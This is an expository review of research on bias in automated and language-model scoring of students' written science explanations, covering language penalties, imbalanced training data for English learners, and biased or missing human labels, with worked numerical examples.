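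An expert in physics education gave 2 points to explanations that covered both the silence and the faint sound without gaps or errors. Partly correct or incomplete explanations, such as "The sound is transmitted via the helmets," got 1 point. Inconsistent explanations, such as "Because these helmets come so close together," got 0.

The expert rated language separately, with up to 2 points for precise vocabulary suited to science and up to 2 for sentences that connected the ideas clearly. Six further experts applied both schemes to eight of the explanations and ranked them in nearly the same order.

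Each of the nine trained scorers paired one of three text-embedding models with one of three classifiers. The researchers trained each scorer on nine-tenths of the explanations and used it to score the remaining tenth, rotating the tenths until every explanation had a score from a model that had not trained on it. The two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, scored every explanation ten times because their output varies from run to run. The researchers prompted them to ignore phrasing and spelling.

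The scorers agreed with the expert on 67% to 78% of the explanations. The trained scorers scored too high more often than too low, whereas 23% of GPT-4.1's scores were too low and 4.5% were too high.

### Why the physics score had to be held constant

Counting how often a scorer marks down well-written and badly written explanations can't show by itself whether language caused the errors. An explanation that deserves 2, the top score, can't be scored too high, and one that deserves 0 can't be scored too low. Students who wrote well also tended to explain the physics well (the correlation was 0.50), so the well-written explanations had more room to be marked down.

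A scorer that ignores language can appear to penalize good writing if the analysis doesn't account for the scores the explanations deserve. For example, a scorer might misscore 20% of explanations by lowering scores of 2 and raising scores of 0. If 40 of 50 well-written explanations deserve 2 and the other 10 deserve 0, and these proportions are reversed for 50 badly written ones, the scorer will mark 8 well-written explanations too low but only 2 badly written ones. Among explanations that deserve 2, however, it marks down 20% of both groups (8 of 40 and 2 of 10).

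Feser and Tschisgale therefore included the expert's physics score in their statistical model to compare explanations with equally good physics. Without that score, the scale would have made any penalty for weak language harder to detect.

In this comparison, the odds of too low a score rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9 for each one-point drop in language quality. The increase was statistically significant for five scorers, including GPT-4.1, and narrowly missed significance for two more.

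Converted to probabilities, the published estimates for GPT-4.1 give a fully correct explanation with the top language score of 4 about a 35% chance of being scored too low. The chance is about 57% with a language score of 3 and about 76% with a 2. These figures are rough. They assume that the odds of too low a score multiply by 2.4 for each point of language quality lost, but the data are compatible with a factor of anywhere from about 1.3 to 4.7.

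Only two scorers were significantly more likely to overrate better-written explanations, and both used a text-embedding model specialised in science education. Feser and Tschisgale suggest that this model may not distinguish scientific writing style from correct science, but they can't test this with their data.

### How far to trust the result

All eleven estimates are in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence, because every scorer read the same 116 explanations and was compared against the same expert's scores. Each trained scorer marked only 7 to 17 explanations too low, and for two of them the statistical model produced implausible odds ratios above 100,000 for the physics score, a common sign of too little data.

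The study used a single task and took all its reference scores from one expert. If that expert marked down clumsy explanations, the scorers' true bias is larger than the estimate, which includes only the part of their penalty that exceeds the expert's.

Most importantly, nobody altered the texts, so a weakly written explanation may differ from a well-written one in more than its language. A generous expert might read "shaking can not go to ear" and credit an idea that is only half expressed, while a scorer scores only what is written. The scorer would then look biased, although the two disagree about how much physics the explanation contains.

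The scoring scheme may also have led the language models to penalize phrasing, even though they were instructed to ignore it. One criterion they received for the lowest category is that an explanation "appears incoherent/fragmentary". A correct explanation in broken sentences can look fragmentary, so a model could lower its score by following the scheme.

### Spelling mistakes matter less than expected

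Earlier studies of trained scorers are more reassuring, but they looked mainly at spelling and grammar. Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017), in *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, used ten short-answer questions, several of them in science, with about 2,200 answers each. About 3% of the words in a sample were misspelled. Correcting the spelling in the test answers left the scorer's agreement with human markers unchanged, at a weighted kappa of 0.68.

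The scorer could still use misspelled words partly because it used short sequences of letters as well as whole words. "Expirment", for example, shares "exp" and "men" with "experiment". Some mistakes were also common enough to learn, such as "streched", which appeared 117 times in answers to one question. When Horbach and colleagues added many random errors, agreement dropped, especially for scorers that used only whole words. On answers that had at least three errors before any were added, the scorer was right about as often as on the rest, but its mistakes tended to be larger.

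In *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations*, Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025) studied grammar in essays by 307 eighth-graders who had designed virtual roller coasters. Their program, PyrEval, checks for six ideas, for example that greater height means greater potential energy. It turns each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning and compares them with those of reference sentences for each idea. PyrEval is designed to give students credit for the listed ideas however they word them, but a correct idea outside the list earns nothing.

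Kim and colleagues hand-checked the 122 essays that contained non-standard features such as missing apostrophes or "then" for "than". PyrEval found the right ideas in the affected sentences 90% of the time. The researchers found discrepancies in 17 essays and attributed none of them to grammar.

That conclusion is a little too strong. One student wrote, "The law conservation of energy states energy can't be gained or lost", and added that this held in a closed system. PyrEval scored the sentence's similarity to the right idea at 0.49, just below the cut-off of 0.5, so it missed the idea. Kim and colleagues attribute the miss to the cut-off, but the missing "of" may have lowered the score just enough to cause it. They could have tested this by adding the word and running the program again. They also did no matching hand-check of the 185 essays without such features, so it isn't clear whether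 90% is worse than usual.

Neither study contradicts Feser and Tschisgale, who left spelling out of their language score and measured vocabulary and connection. A reader can still identify the idea when a student misspells "vibration", but a vague word or a missing link between cause and effect can leave the reader unsure whether the student has the idea at all.

Trained scorers can also give too much credit to answers that have the right parts in the wrong order. For one question in *Automatic Short Math Answer Grading via In-context Meta-learning* (2022), a common correct answer was 15/3 = 5. The trained scorer tended to score "5/3=15" too high, yet it took marks off another answer for a spelling mistake.

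### Experiments that change only the language

The evidence on language models is mixed. Feser and Tschisgale cite one comparison in which such models gave linguistic features more weight than human raters did. They also cite *Is GPT-4 fair?* (Rodrigues, Xavier and colleagues, 2025), which found no difference in the accuracy of content scores for native and non-native speakers. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of fairness, since the bell-jar tool was right 85% of the time for both groups and still widened the gap between them.

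Rewriting an answer and scoring both versions gives stronger evidence. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They made three versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one in slang and one with the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were told not to penalise style or non-standard English, and scored every answer on a scale of 1 to 10.

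Both models penalised the essays anyway. Slang lowered scores by 1.9 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen, non-native phrasing by 1.35 and 0.9, and grammatical errors by 0.6 and 0.3. The only significant difference among twelve comparisons in mathematics and programming was the 0.4 points Qwen took off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing.

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as marking becomes more subjective. That is plausible, since a model can mark "boom x = 4" without considering the "boom". But the models gave nearly all the mathematics answers close to full marks, which left little room for a difference to appear. The original answers were also all good, so the experiment can't show what happens to a half-right explanation, where the scorer has to decide what the student meant. Marking a short physics explanation is probably more subjective than marking an equation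 and less subjective than marking an essay.

Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, found 394 real answers on ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics, that contained a grammatical feature of African American English, such as "you is adding". They made a copy of each answer with that feature changed to standard English. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 4, giving the originals an average of 1.36 and the copies 1.39, a difference well within what chance could produce.

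But the change was small. Most copies kept their spelling mistakes and other non-standard features. At least one copy also changed the mathematics. The student had written that nobody could pay more than 12 dollars, and the copy said that anyone could.

Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a second prompt that described the dialect and told the model not to mark it down. Average scores rose to 1.70 for the originals and 1.67 for the copies, which they see as a promising sign for writing prompts that reduce bias. But the second prompt also changed the rubric, so it measured something slightly different, which is easy to miss when comparing only how the two prompts treat dialect. The first prompt reserved 4 points for correct work "with complete explanation or justification", and the second asked only for complete and correct work. The easier standard alone could have raised both averages, and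 it would explain why the copies gained almost as much as the originals.

### Is the task at fault, or the assessor?

STEM teachers show a similar bias, so Feser and Tschisgale suggest that the difficulty may come more from the task than from the assessor. Any person or machine judging understanding from a written explanation has to rely on its language.

The experiment by Jadhav and colleagues gives this view some support, since the same models with the same instructions penalised style heavily in essays and hardly at all in mathematics. But there is some evidence that the design of the scorer also matters, so the task may not be the whole explanation.

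In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer for written answers about situations at work and in teams. Language models look in each answer for particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a conventional statistical formula uses the results to calculate a score from 1 to 5. Random typing errors had little effect until they affected more than 30% of the characters. When Walsh and Ivan simplified the answers from about a tenth-grade to a fifth-grade reading level, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 3.00.

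The test measures personal skills rather than science, and Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs it. Their simplified answers were also clear, so they don't show how the scorer would treat a muddled one. Even so, a scorer that must look for specified ideas seems a better choice for science than one that learns its own signs of quality. The task makes language hard to ignore, but the tool's makers can still influence how much it counts.

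The source of the bias also affects how much a school gains by having teachers check the scores. Suppose 100 students write correct explanations in weak language. The tool marks 40 of them too low, and a teacher marking alone would mark 30 too low. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 12, and they will disagree on about 46. If the teacher rereads those 46 and gets them all right, only about 12 students keep a score that is too low.

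If the same clumsy sentences mislead both the teacher and the tool, all 30 of the teacher's mistakes may be among the tool's 40. They will disagree on only 10 of the 100 explanations, and 30 students will keep the wrong score. The school would see 90% agreement and might conclude that the tool works well.

For such cases, Feser and Tschisgale propose a separate program that picks out weakly written explanations and sends them to the teacher with a reminder to judge the physics apart from the language. They leave open whether a reminder is enough to overcome the habit of judging the two together. Reviewing these explanations would also take teachers time, mostly in classes with many students still learning the language.

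If the task is the main difficulty, another option is to change it. A teacher who isn't sure what a student meant about the astronauts could ask whether they would hear each other if both pressed their helmets against the same metal rod. A student who understands that sound travels through solids can answer yes with very little language. Half of those who don't understand might guess correctly, so the teacher would need several such questions.

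## Collecting the training data

Two of the sources of bias that Suresh and Guttag describe matter most when collecting training data. Representation bias occurs when the data include too few examples from some students, and historical bias occurs when accurate records reflect unequal schooling. Both can appear in a dataset as a group with low scores, but collecting more data can fix only representation bias.

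### What more data can fix

Suppose the bell-jar program uses records of earlier students to choose each new student's starting lesson before she has answered anything. In this district, 60% of fluent students can explain why the bell goes silent, but only 30% of English learners can, because the school took many of them out of science for extra English lessons.

If the makers have records for just ten English learners, the share who can explain the bell might easily come out at 10% or 50%. With a thousand records, it will almost certainly fall within four points of 30%. But the share is 30% because of the missed lessons, so even a million records would not raise it. A program that starts every English learner on the vibration lesson, because most of them need it, will misplace 30 in every 100 however much data it has. To place those students correctly, someone has to ask them a question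 about sound.

Historical bias is less of a problem for a scorer, because it works from the student's own answer. A scorer that reads every answer correctly will report 30% and 60%. Those figures are unbiased by the statistical standard and help a school see which students it has failed to teach. But if learner English usually goes with low marks in the training data, the scorer may learn to treat the English itself as a sign of a weak answer.

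Grades in university physics are an example of accurate but unequal records. In *Inclusion and Equity as a Paradigm Shift for Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Roscoe, Salehi and colleagues describe introductory courses at three institutions where women, first-generation students and students from underrepresented racial minorities got lower grades than their classmates. When Salehi's team controlled for students' mathematics scores on college entrance tests and their results on a physics test taken before the course, the gaps were no longer statistically significant. Demographic group alone explained at most 3% of the variation in grades, and adding the two measures of preparation raised the figure to between 20% and 30%.

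A predictor trained on those grades would learn a real pattern, which ten thousand more transcripts would confirm. Roscoe and colleagues attribute the differences in preparation largely to under-resourced high schools and note that most introductory courses are designed for well-prepared students. The same students might have earned different grades in a course that assumed less preparation, but records from the existing course can't show how different they would have been.

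The group with the lowest scores can be a large one. *Investigating Sampling Impacts on an LLM-Based AI Scoring Approach* (Zhang, Johnson and Ruan, 2024) used 13 questions from a state science test. On every question, human markers gave Hispanic or Latino students the lowest average of the four groups compared. On one question their average was 0.33 out of 2, against 0.57 for white students and 0.86 for Asian students. A shortage of Hispanic students in the data can't be the reason, because they were about half of the students who took the test.

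### A subgroup hidden in the average

Underrepresentation is easy to miss because makers usually report one accuracy figure for everybody. Suppose English learners write 15% of the answers, and a scorer is right on 75% of theirs and 93% of the rest:

0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.93 = 0.903

The maker can truthfully advertise 90.3% accuracy, even though English learners get a wrong score more than three times as often as other students. Raising accuracy for English learners to 93%, the same as for other students, would add only 2.7 points to the advertised figure.

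Smaller groups are even easier to miss. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same California science test as Guo and colleagues. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and on the median question only 3.76% of their answers earned the top score of 2. Their top-scoring answers therefore made up about half a percent of all answers. A scorer could get all of them wrong and lose only about half a percentage point of overall accuracy. If the bell-jar program's 2,000 training answers had the same proportions, about 284 would come from English learners, and about 11 of those would have the top score.

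The usual training objective also averages the error over all answers, and Wang and colleagues show that each group then influences the model in proportion to its share of the data. The scorer therefore learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent students.

### Experiments with the mixture

The obvious test is to train the same model on answers from different mixtures of students. *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness* (Latif, Zhai and Liu, 2023) was an early attempt. It used six high-school science questions, such as whether water will warm up when a falling weight turns a paddle wheel in it. The researchers trained two language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on answers from boys only, from girls only and from both.

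Accuracy did not differ significantly between the models. The averages in the paper don't support the abstract's claim that training on one gender widened the gap between boys' and girls' average scores. The gap in the human scores was 0.096 points. Three of the four single-gender models produced smaller gaps (0.060, 0.074 and 0.081) and the fourth produced a larger one (0.121). Both models trained on both genders produced slightly larger gaps than the human scores (0.108 and 0.115). Some of the published differences from the human gap also don't match these averages.

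The mixed models did better on another measure, which compares how often a model makes the same kind of error for boys and for girls. But they were trained on 909 to 1,148 answers per question, and the single-gender models on 342 to 478. The experiment can't separate the effect of the mixture from the effect of having twice as much data.

Guo and colleagues ran a larger version with English learners, using 21 eighth-grade questions from the California test. For each question, they trained BERT on four sets of answers: only English learners' answers, only other students' answers, the natural mixture, and a mixture with equal numbers from both groups. Depending on the question, they had about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 answers from English learners.

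The mix of English learners' and other students' answers made no significant difference when models were trained on 30,000 or 1,000 answers. With 200 answers, models trained only on English learners' answers had a median accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.76 for models trained on a balanced mix.

The 0.54 may reflect the mix of scores in the training and test data rather than the quality of English learners' answers. Wang and colleagues report that about 60% of the questions of this size had ten or fewer top-scoring answers from English learners, so a model trained only on English learners' answers saw almost no examples of a 2. Guo and colleagues then tested it mostly on other students' answers, which earn a 2 more often. The balanced models may also have had more answers to learn from.

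At the smallest size, balancing also made the score gap between the groups smaller than it was in the human scores. This could be an improvement, if the human markers were too hard on English learners, or a side effect of scores bunching together, which narrows any gap. Zhang and colleagues found slightly less spread in their models' scores than in the human ones.

Training BERT on equal numbers of white, Asian, Hispanic and other students neither improved nor worsened the fairness of its scoring across 13 questions, although the researchers had expected it to help. For each question, they trained BERT once on a random sample of about 1,000 answers and twice on balanced samples of about 550. Among students with the same estimated true score, the models' average scores were within 0.2 points of the human raters' averages for every group, and mostly within 0.1.

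This result has at least two possible explanations. Asian students, the smallest group, were about 10% of test takers, so the random sample already contained about 100 of their answers, which may have been enough. The balanced samples were also about half the size of the random one, which may have cancelled a small benefit from balance. If so, equal sampling is still useful to a maker who can afford to mark only 500 answers.

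Groups can have different average marks even when the training data includes the same number of students from each. If 140 Hispanic students and 140 Asian students each supply an answer, the Hispanic students' answers will still have lower marks on average, and the model can learn to associate ethnicity with marks. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking equal numbers of answers from each group at each score level, which would remove that association, but they did not have enough answers to try this.

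### Twenty more answers

Wang and colleagues took five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained BERT on 1% of the training data, or about 1,400 answers per question. Based on the published counts, each training set would have contained only about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers from English learners.

They then compared the share of fluent students who got a 2 with the share of English learners who did. On all five questions, the gap was wider in the scorer's results than in the human scores, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0%. If very few English learners deserve a 2, even this small increase may affect a large share of them. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 English learners deserve a 2 and the scorer gives it to only 30 of them, while fluent students get the right number. The gap widens by one percentage point, and a quarter of the English learners who deserve a 2 don't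 get it.

Adding 20 more real answers of this kind reduced the widening on four of the five questions. On one it fell from 0.97 points to 0.25, on another only from 1.35 to 1.31, and on the fifth it grew slightly. Results varied widely between training runs, so the average improvement is more credible than the figure for any one question. Copying the few existing answers, or having GPT-4o paraphrase them, helped little and sometimes made matters worse, presumably because this added no new examples of how English learners explain things well.

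The mathematical argument in *BRIDGE the Gap* is about a group's share of the data, which stays the same when developers collect ten times as much of the same mixture. If only the share mattered, a scorer trained on the full data would widen the gap as much as one trained on 1%. A comparison of the two California studies suggests otherwise. The natural mixture in the study by Guo and colleagues, which included 30,000 answers from English learners, widened the median gap in average scores by only 0.004 points. Wang and colleagues found that it widened by 0.003 to 0.028 points with 1% of the training data.

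A large model with enough examples from both groups can probably learn how each writes without getting worse at either, so a group's small share of the data no longer does much harm. Developers who are short of data should therefore look for the kinds of answers that are missing, such as correct explanations in learner English, before trying to include equal numbers of students from each group.

Training a tool on a mix of students can also make it work worse when the same signs mean different things in different groups. Baker and Hawn describe software that detected students' emotions. Training it on urban, rural and suburban students together made it less accurate for all three groups than training a separate detector for each.

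### Answers written by a machine

Good answers from English learners can be scarce, so Wang and colleagues also generated some. They gave GPT-4o a top-scoring answer by a fluent student and a real answer by an English learner, and told it to express the fluent student's content in the English learner's language patterns. A second model, trained to tell real answers from generated ones, removed generated answers that looked artificial.

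Twenty generated answers often worked as well as or better than twenty real ones. On one question, real answers had reduced the widening only from 1.35 points to 1.31, while generated answers reduced it to 0.50. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

The method depends on being able to separate an answer's science from its language. As evidence that this is possible, Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier using BERT's numerical representations could often tell English learners' answers from other students' answers with the same score. They infer that the difference is one of style, since equal scores should mean equal content. But it is doubtful that equal scores mean equal content on a scale from 0 to 2. Two students can each get 1 point for the bell jar, one for saying that sound needs a material and the other for saying that the pump removed the air, and English learners may differ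 from other students in which of these they tend to say.

The generated answers automatically got the top score without anyone marking them, so the model learned that correct science in learner English is worth 2 points, whether or not human markers would have agreed. Adding these answers therefore changes the marking as well as the sample. The new rule may well be right, and it may explain why generated answers sometimes do better than real ones.

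Research on generated essays is mixed. *Augmenting AI scoring of essays with GPT-generated responses* (2026) found that training on them could reduce large differences between human and AI scores for groups with too few training essays, though the resulting scorers did not perform equally well on every essay question. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* found that when GPT-4 and GPT-4o were asked to write essays as members of particular racial and ethnic groups, the essays did not closely match the real distribution of groups.

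### Pretraining text

All the scorers in these experiments started from a language model that somebody else had pretrained on general text. Zhang and colleagues warn that such models absorb the biases and stereotypes in that text. They cite a study by Johnson and Zhang, in which GPT-4o was better at predicting the race or ethnicity of an essay's writer than at scoring the essay without examples.

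Prompted models help isolate this source of bias because they are not trained on scored student work for the task. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer students' gender and first language from a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays, and examined how it scored them. They found that GPT-4o could infer first language to some extent, and that its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native.

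This doesn't prove that GPT-4o bases marks on a student's inferred identity. The essays most clearly written by non-native speakers may also have the most unusual phrasing, which could make them harder for anyone to score. The rewriting experiment by Jadhav and colleagues is better evidence that phrasing alone matters, but it can't show whether the models learned this in pretraining or in later preference training.

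Pretraining text can have the same two faults as student data. It may contain too few good scientific explanations in learner English, or plenty of writing in which people treat such English as a sign of ignorance. More text of the same kind might help with the shortage but not with the prejudice. A school can't inspect the text, so it can only test the model's scores.

### How studies describe their students

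Outsiders can't check the student data behind most tools. Baker and Hawn report that researchers in educational data mining have developed many models on unrepresentative groups of students, and that many papers don't report which students were tested. Research on teaching has a similar problem. According to Roscoe and colleagues, a 2020 review of more than 250 studies of active learning found only 15 that reported results by demographic group.

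Shared datasets often lack demographic information. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) identified only two public essay collections that record students' demographics. The larger, PERSUADE 2.0, has more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, and its records include gender, disability and whether the student is a native English speaker. It contains no short science answers, so researchers checking a tool that scores physics answers for bias need other data, such as answers from a state testing programme.

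A reader can learn very little from overall accuracy about how a tool treats a small group. Suppose a paper reports 90.3% accuracy and says that 15% of the answers came from English learners. The scorer's accuracy for English learners could be as low as (0.903 − 0.85) / 0.15, or about 35%, if it scored every other student's answer correctly. It could also be 100%, if all the errors were on other students' answers. Without the 15% figure, the reader can't work out even that range.

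## Labelling student work

Even a well-mixed collection of student answers has to be marked before a scorer can learn from it. If the teachers' marks on the bell-jar tool's 2,000 answers differ systematically from what the answers deserve, the tool has label bias. This is hard to detect because makers normally train and test the scorer on marks from the same raters.

### From rubric to training set

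A student who writes "No air in jar so shaking can not go to ear" has more or less said that the pump removed the air, but a rater has to decide whether "shaking can not go" also expresses the rubric's other idea, that sound needs a material to travel through.

A loose rubric leaves more room for a rater's beliefs about the writer to affect the score. According to ASCD, an association for educators, David Quinn of the University of Southern California ran a randomised study in 2020 in which 1,549 teachers assessed the same piece of writing, presented as the work of either a Black or a white student. Quinn reports in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* that teachers using a general grade-level scale were 4.7 percentage points more likely to rate the writing at or above grade level when it was presented as a white student's. The gap almost vanished when they used a rubric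 with specific criteria. Specific criteria can still be unfair in other ways. If a rubric requires the word "medium", an English learner who doesn't use it loses a point, even if raters apply the rule equally to every student.

Raters train on sample answers that a committee has already scored. If all the 2-point samples are in fluent English, raters learn to expect fluency in a 2-point answer. The qualifying test then screens out people who disagree with the committee's scores, including anyone who would rightly give an English learner's answer 2 points where the committee gave it 1.

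In double scoring, a second rater independently marks some or all of the answers. Two raters who trained on the same samples may well both give the English learner 1 point. Adjudication won't help her then, because the expert sees only the answers on which the raters disagreed.

Finally, the makers reduce the ratings for each answer to one number. If the raters gave 2 and 1, the makers might use the expert's decision, average the marks or drop the answer as unreliable. Dropping disputed answers changes the mix of students in the data if raters disagree more often about some groups than others. Suppose 284 of the 2,000 answers come from English learners, and raters disagree on 40% of those and 10% of the rest. Dropping every disputed answer leaves 170 from English learners and 1,544 from other students, so the English learners' share falls from 14.2% to 9.9%.

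### Perfect agreement with wrong labels

Suppose 1,000 students in group A and 1,000 in group B understand sound equally well, and 500 in each group deserve credit for their answers. Raters mark group A correctly but miss 100 of the deserving students in group B. With 1 for credit and 0 for none, two possible scorers compare like this:

| | Credited in A | Credited in B | Mean score gap | Agreement with raters |
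|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 500 | 400 | 0.10 | |
| Scorer that copies the raters | 500 | 400 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Scorer that is always right | 500 | 500 | 0.00 | 95% |

The copying scorer agrees with the raters on all 2,000 answers, so it reproduces their gap exactly and would pass a comparison like the one Guo and colleagues made. But the true gap is zero, and one in five students in group B who deserve credit gets none.

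The scorer that is always right looks worse on both measures. It disagrees with the raters on 100 answers, and its gap differs from theirs by 0.10. A developer who chose by agreement with the raters would pick the biased scorer, and might think the correct one was too generous to group B.

Measuring how well a scorer agrees with biased labels can't show that the labels are biased. A scorer that copies the labels gets a perfect result on any measure that compares its scores with them, however large the test set. Evidence of the bias has to come from another source, such as an experiment on the raters or a separate measure of what the students understand.

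### How far teachers' marks are biased

The cleanest experiments give teachers identical work under different names. In *Studying Gender Bias in Physics Grading*, Hofer (2015) asked 780 physics teachers in Switzerland, Austria and Germany to grade the same answer to a physics question, varying only the student's gender and whether the student specialised in languages or science. Teachers early in their careers gave the girl a lower grade, except for German men, who showed no bias at any stage. The difference disappeared with experience. Among teachers with five years' experience or less, the girl's grade was on average 0.7 lower in Switzerland and 0.9 lower in Austria. These differences are large, but the study tested only one answer.

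In an American experiment reported in *Teachers' race and gender biases and the moderating effects of their beliefs*, Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian (2023) recruited 458 teachers and analysed the ratings of 413. Each teacher marked 18 real mathematics solutions with randomly assigned names suggesting a Black, Hispanic or white boy or girl. The marks for correctness did not differ by gender or race, although the study was large enough to detect differences of about 0.07 standard deviations.

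The teachers also guessed each student's mathematical ability on a 100-point scale. When a solution wasn't fully correct, they rated boys 0.7 points (0.03 standard deviations) higher than girls. This small difference was no longer significant when the researchers gave full weight to teachers who had guessed the purpose of the study. Still, it is safer for makers of AI tools to ask raters whether a solution is correct than how able the student is.

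Other experiments suggest that bias varies from teacher to teacher. Avitzour and Choen found that mathematics teachers with stronger implicit gender stereotypes were more likely to favour boys when marking exam papers on which the researchers had changed the student's apparent gender. *Bias in grading*, a meta-analysis of 20 experiments with 1,935 graders, found that information such as a student's race, unattractiveness or poor earlier results had a significant overall effect on grading.

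Teachers' grades often favour girls. In *Gender Differences in Teacher Grading Across School Subjects*, Otten (2026) compared German ninth-graders' grades with their results on standardised tests scored by people who knew nothing about the students. In mathematics, boys led by 0.16 standard deviations on the test, but girls led by about 0.08 in teachers' grades, a shift of 0.24 towards girls. The shift was smaller in physics (0.10), chemistry (0.11) and biology (0.07). Among mathematics teachers with less than two years' experience, it reached 0.46.

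In *Boys Lag Behind*, Terrier (2020) found that sixth-grade girls' mathematics grades in 35 French middle schools were 6% higher than boys', relative to anonymous marking. The gap doesn't always favour girls. *Assessments in Education* (2022), a review, describes a Danish study by Burgess and colleagues in which teachers graded boys more leniently than the examinations did.

These comparisons don't isolate prejudice, since German grades also count oral participation and Otten can't separate bias from rewards for effort or compliance. Whatever the cause, this matters to developers because a model trained on course grades learns to predict grades that reflect all of these influences.

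A bias in a group's favour can also do harm. Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026), in *Discrimination in Grading?*, found that German students from immigrant families trailed their classmates in mathematics, but that the gap was 0.20 standard deviations smaller in teachers' grades than on anonymous tests. About half of this difference arose because these students were more often in classes or schools with lenient grading. An early-warning system trained on such grades could fail to flag some of these students when they need help.

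Even a perfectly fair teacher can look biased next to an imperfect test. Suppose children from poorer families average 60 on a test and children from richer families average 80, and 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in knowledge. One child from each group scores 70. The best estimate of each child's true level lies closer to the group average:

- Poorer child: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68
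- Richer child: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72

A teacher who knew the true levels would rate such children four points apart on average, and a researcher comparing children with equal test scores would record that difference as bias. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) estimates that this effect explains 35% to 43% of the apparent bias by social background in Dutch teachers' recommendations for secondary school, which leaves more than half of the gap. Bredtmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu in the United States, where allowing for test error reversed the apparent bias. After the correction, teachers rated Black students as higher-achieving than white students with the same test performance.

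Much of this evidence concerns teachers who know, or think they know, who the student is, so it applies most directly to tools trained on classroom grades. People who mark answers to train an automated scorer often don't see names, but they can see how the student writes.

### Copying the raters and departing from them

Wilson and Huang (2024), in *Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners*, tested a writing scorer called MI Write on 2,829 students in grades 3 to 5. They compared how well its scores and human scores predicted results on a test designed for English learners and on the state's general writing test. For English learners, MI Write's scores predicted results about as well as human scores did. But both sets of scores were less closely related to state test results for English learners than for other students. Wilson and Huang conclude that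 MI Write reproduced the biases of human scoring and was not uniquely biased.

A scorer that copied human marking would produce this pattern. But the same pattern could appear if the state test measured English learners' writing less well, because that would weaken the link between the first essay's score and the test score, no matter who marked the essay.

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that a traditional scorer and prompted language models both differed from human scores for English learners. The traditional scorer had larger overall gaps, while the language models had subtler disparities. In science, researchers trained scorers on arguments written by 933 middle-school students in the San Francisco Bay Area. Scoring each part of an argument separately and adding up the scores worked better overall than giving one general score, but it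 was biased on some questions when the writer was an English learner.

AI scorers can also be biased towards mid-range scores. *Culturally and linguistically "Blind" or Biased?* compared a scorer with experienced teachers on scientific models drawn by multilingual elementary students and found weak agreement (kappa = 0.33). The scorer tended to give mid-range scores, while the teachers used more of the scale. The sample was small, but a scorer with this tendency would underrate the best drawings.

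A scorer that disagrees with the raters is not always wrong. In the two-group example, the scorer that was always right disagreed with the raters on 100 answers, all from group B. A researcher needs some reason to trust the raters on those particular answers before treating the disagreement as bias.

### Students who have no label

Missing labels can mislead a model as badly as wrong marks. Suppose 200 applicants to a physics course have weak school mathematics grades. Staff interview them all and admit the 40 who reason best aloud, of whom 30 pass. The other 160 never get a label. The university's records contain the school grades but not the interviews, so a model trained on these records will give any applicant with weak grades a 75% chance of passing.

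Nobody knows how the 160 rejected applicants would have done. The true pass rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 15% (30/200), if all the rejected applicants would have failed, to 95% (190/200), if all would have passed. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determined which of them exist. If the university replaced the interviews with the predictor, it could admit many students who had little chance of passing.

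Referral creates the same problem inside schools. Copur-Gencturk and colleagues cite research in which teachers' recommendations for gifted programmes and special education differed by students' race. Suppose two groups of 1,000 students each contain 50 who would qualify for advanced mathematics. Teachers refer 40 of them from the first group and 20 from the second, and everyone they refer takes an accurate test. A predictor that treats untested students as unqualified will learn that the first group has twice as many qualified students. Checking the test for bias would not reveal the error, because it comes from the referrals. Leaving out the untested students doesn't solve the problem either, because the predictor then learns only from the kind of student teachers already refer.

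Disciplinary records depend on a similar decision, because a record exists only if a staff member chose to write one. If a school used records like those in Baker and Hawn's school-violence example to predict who would drop out of a laboratory course, its predictions would depend partly on which students staff chose to report.

### Labels written by language models

Human marking is expensive, so some developers now have a language model write most of the labels. In *Cyborg Data* (2025), researchers trained a large model on as little as 10% of the human-marked essays in the PERSUADE collection and used its scores as labels for the rest. Relative to the human scores, the model marked down English learners more than native speakers, students with disabilities more than those without, and students from poor families more than other students. Its scores for American Indian and Alaska Native students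 were on average 0.106 standard deviations lower than the human scores.

The researchers point out that the large model gave noticeably fewer 6s, the top score, when it had seen only 10% of the original marks. This could explain why scores fell in general, but it doesn't explain well why they fell further for English learners, who presumably got fewer 6s to begin with.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that instruction-tuned language models tended to score essays lower than human raters did, although one large model, Llama-3.1-70B, was only 0.05 points below them on one collection of essays. If a model scores everyone half a point too low, its makers can easily correct this by adding half a point, and the gaps between groups don't change. If scores are too low by different amounts for different groups, each group needs its own correction, which a school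 may have no right to apply.

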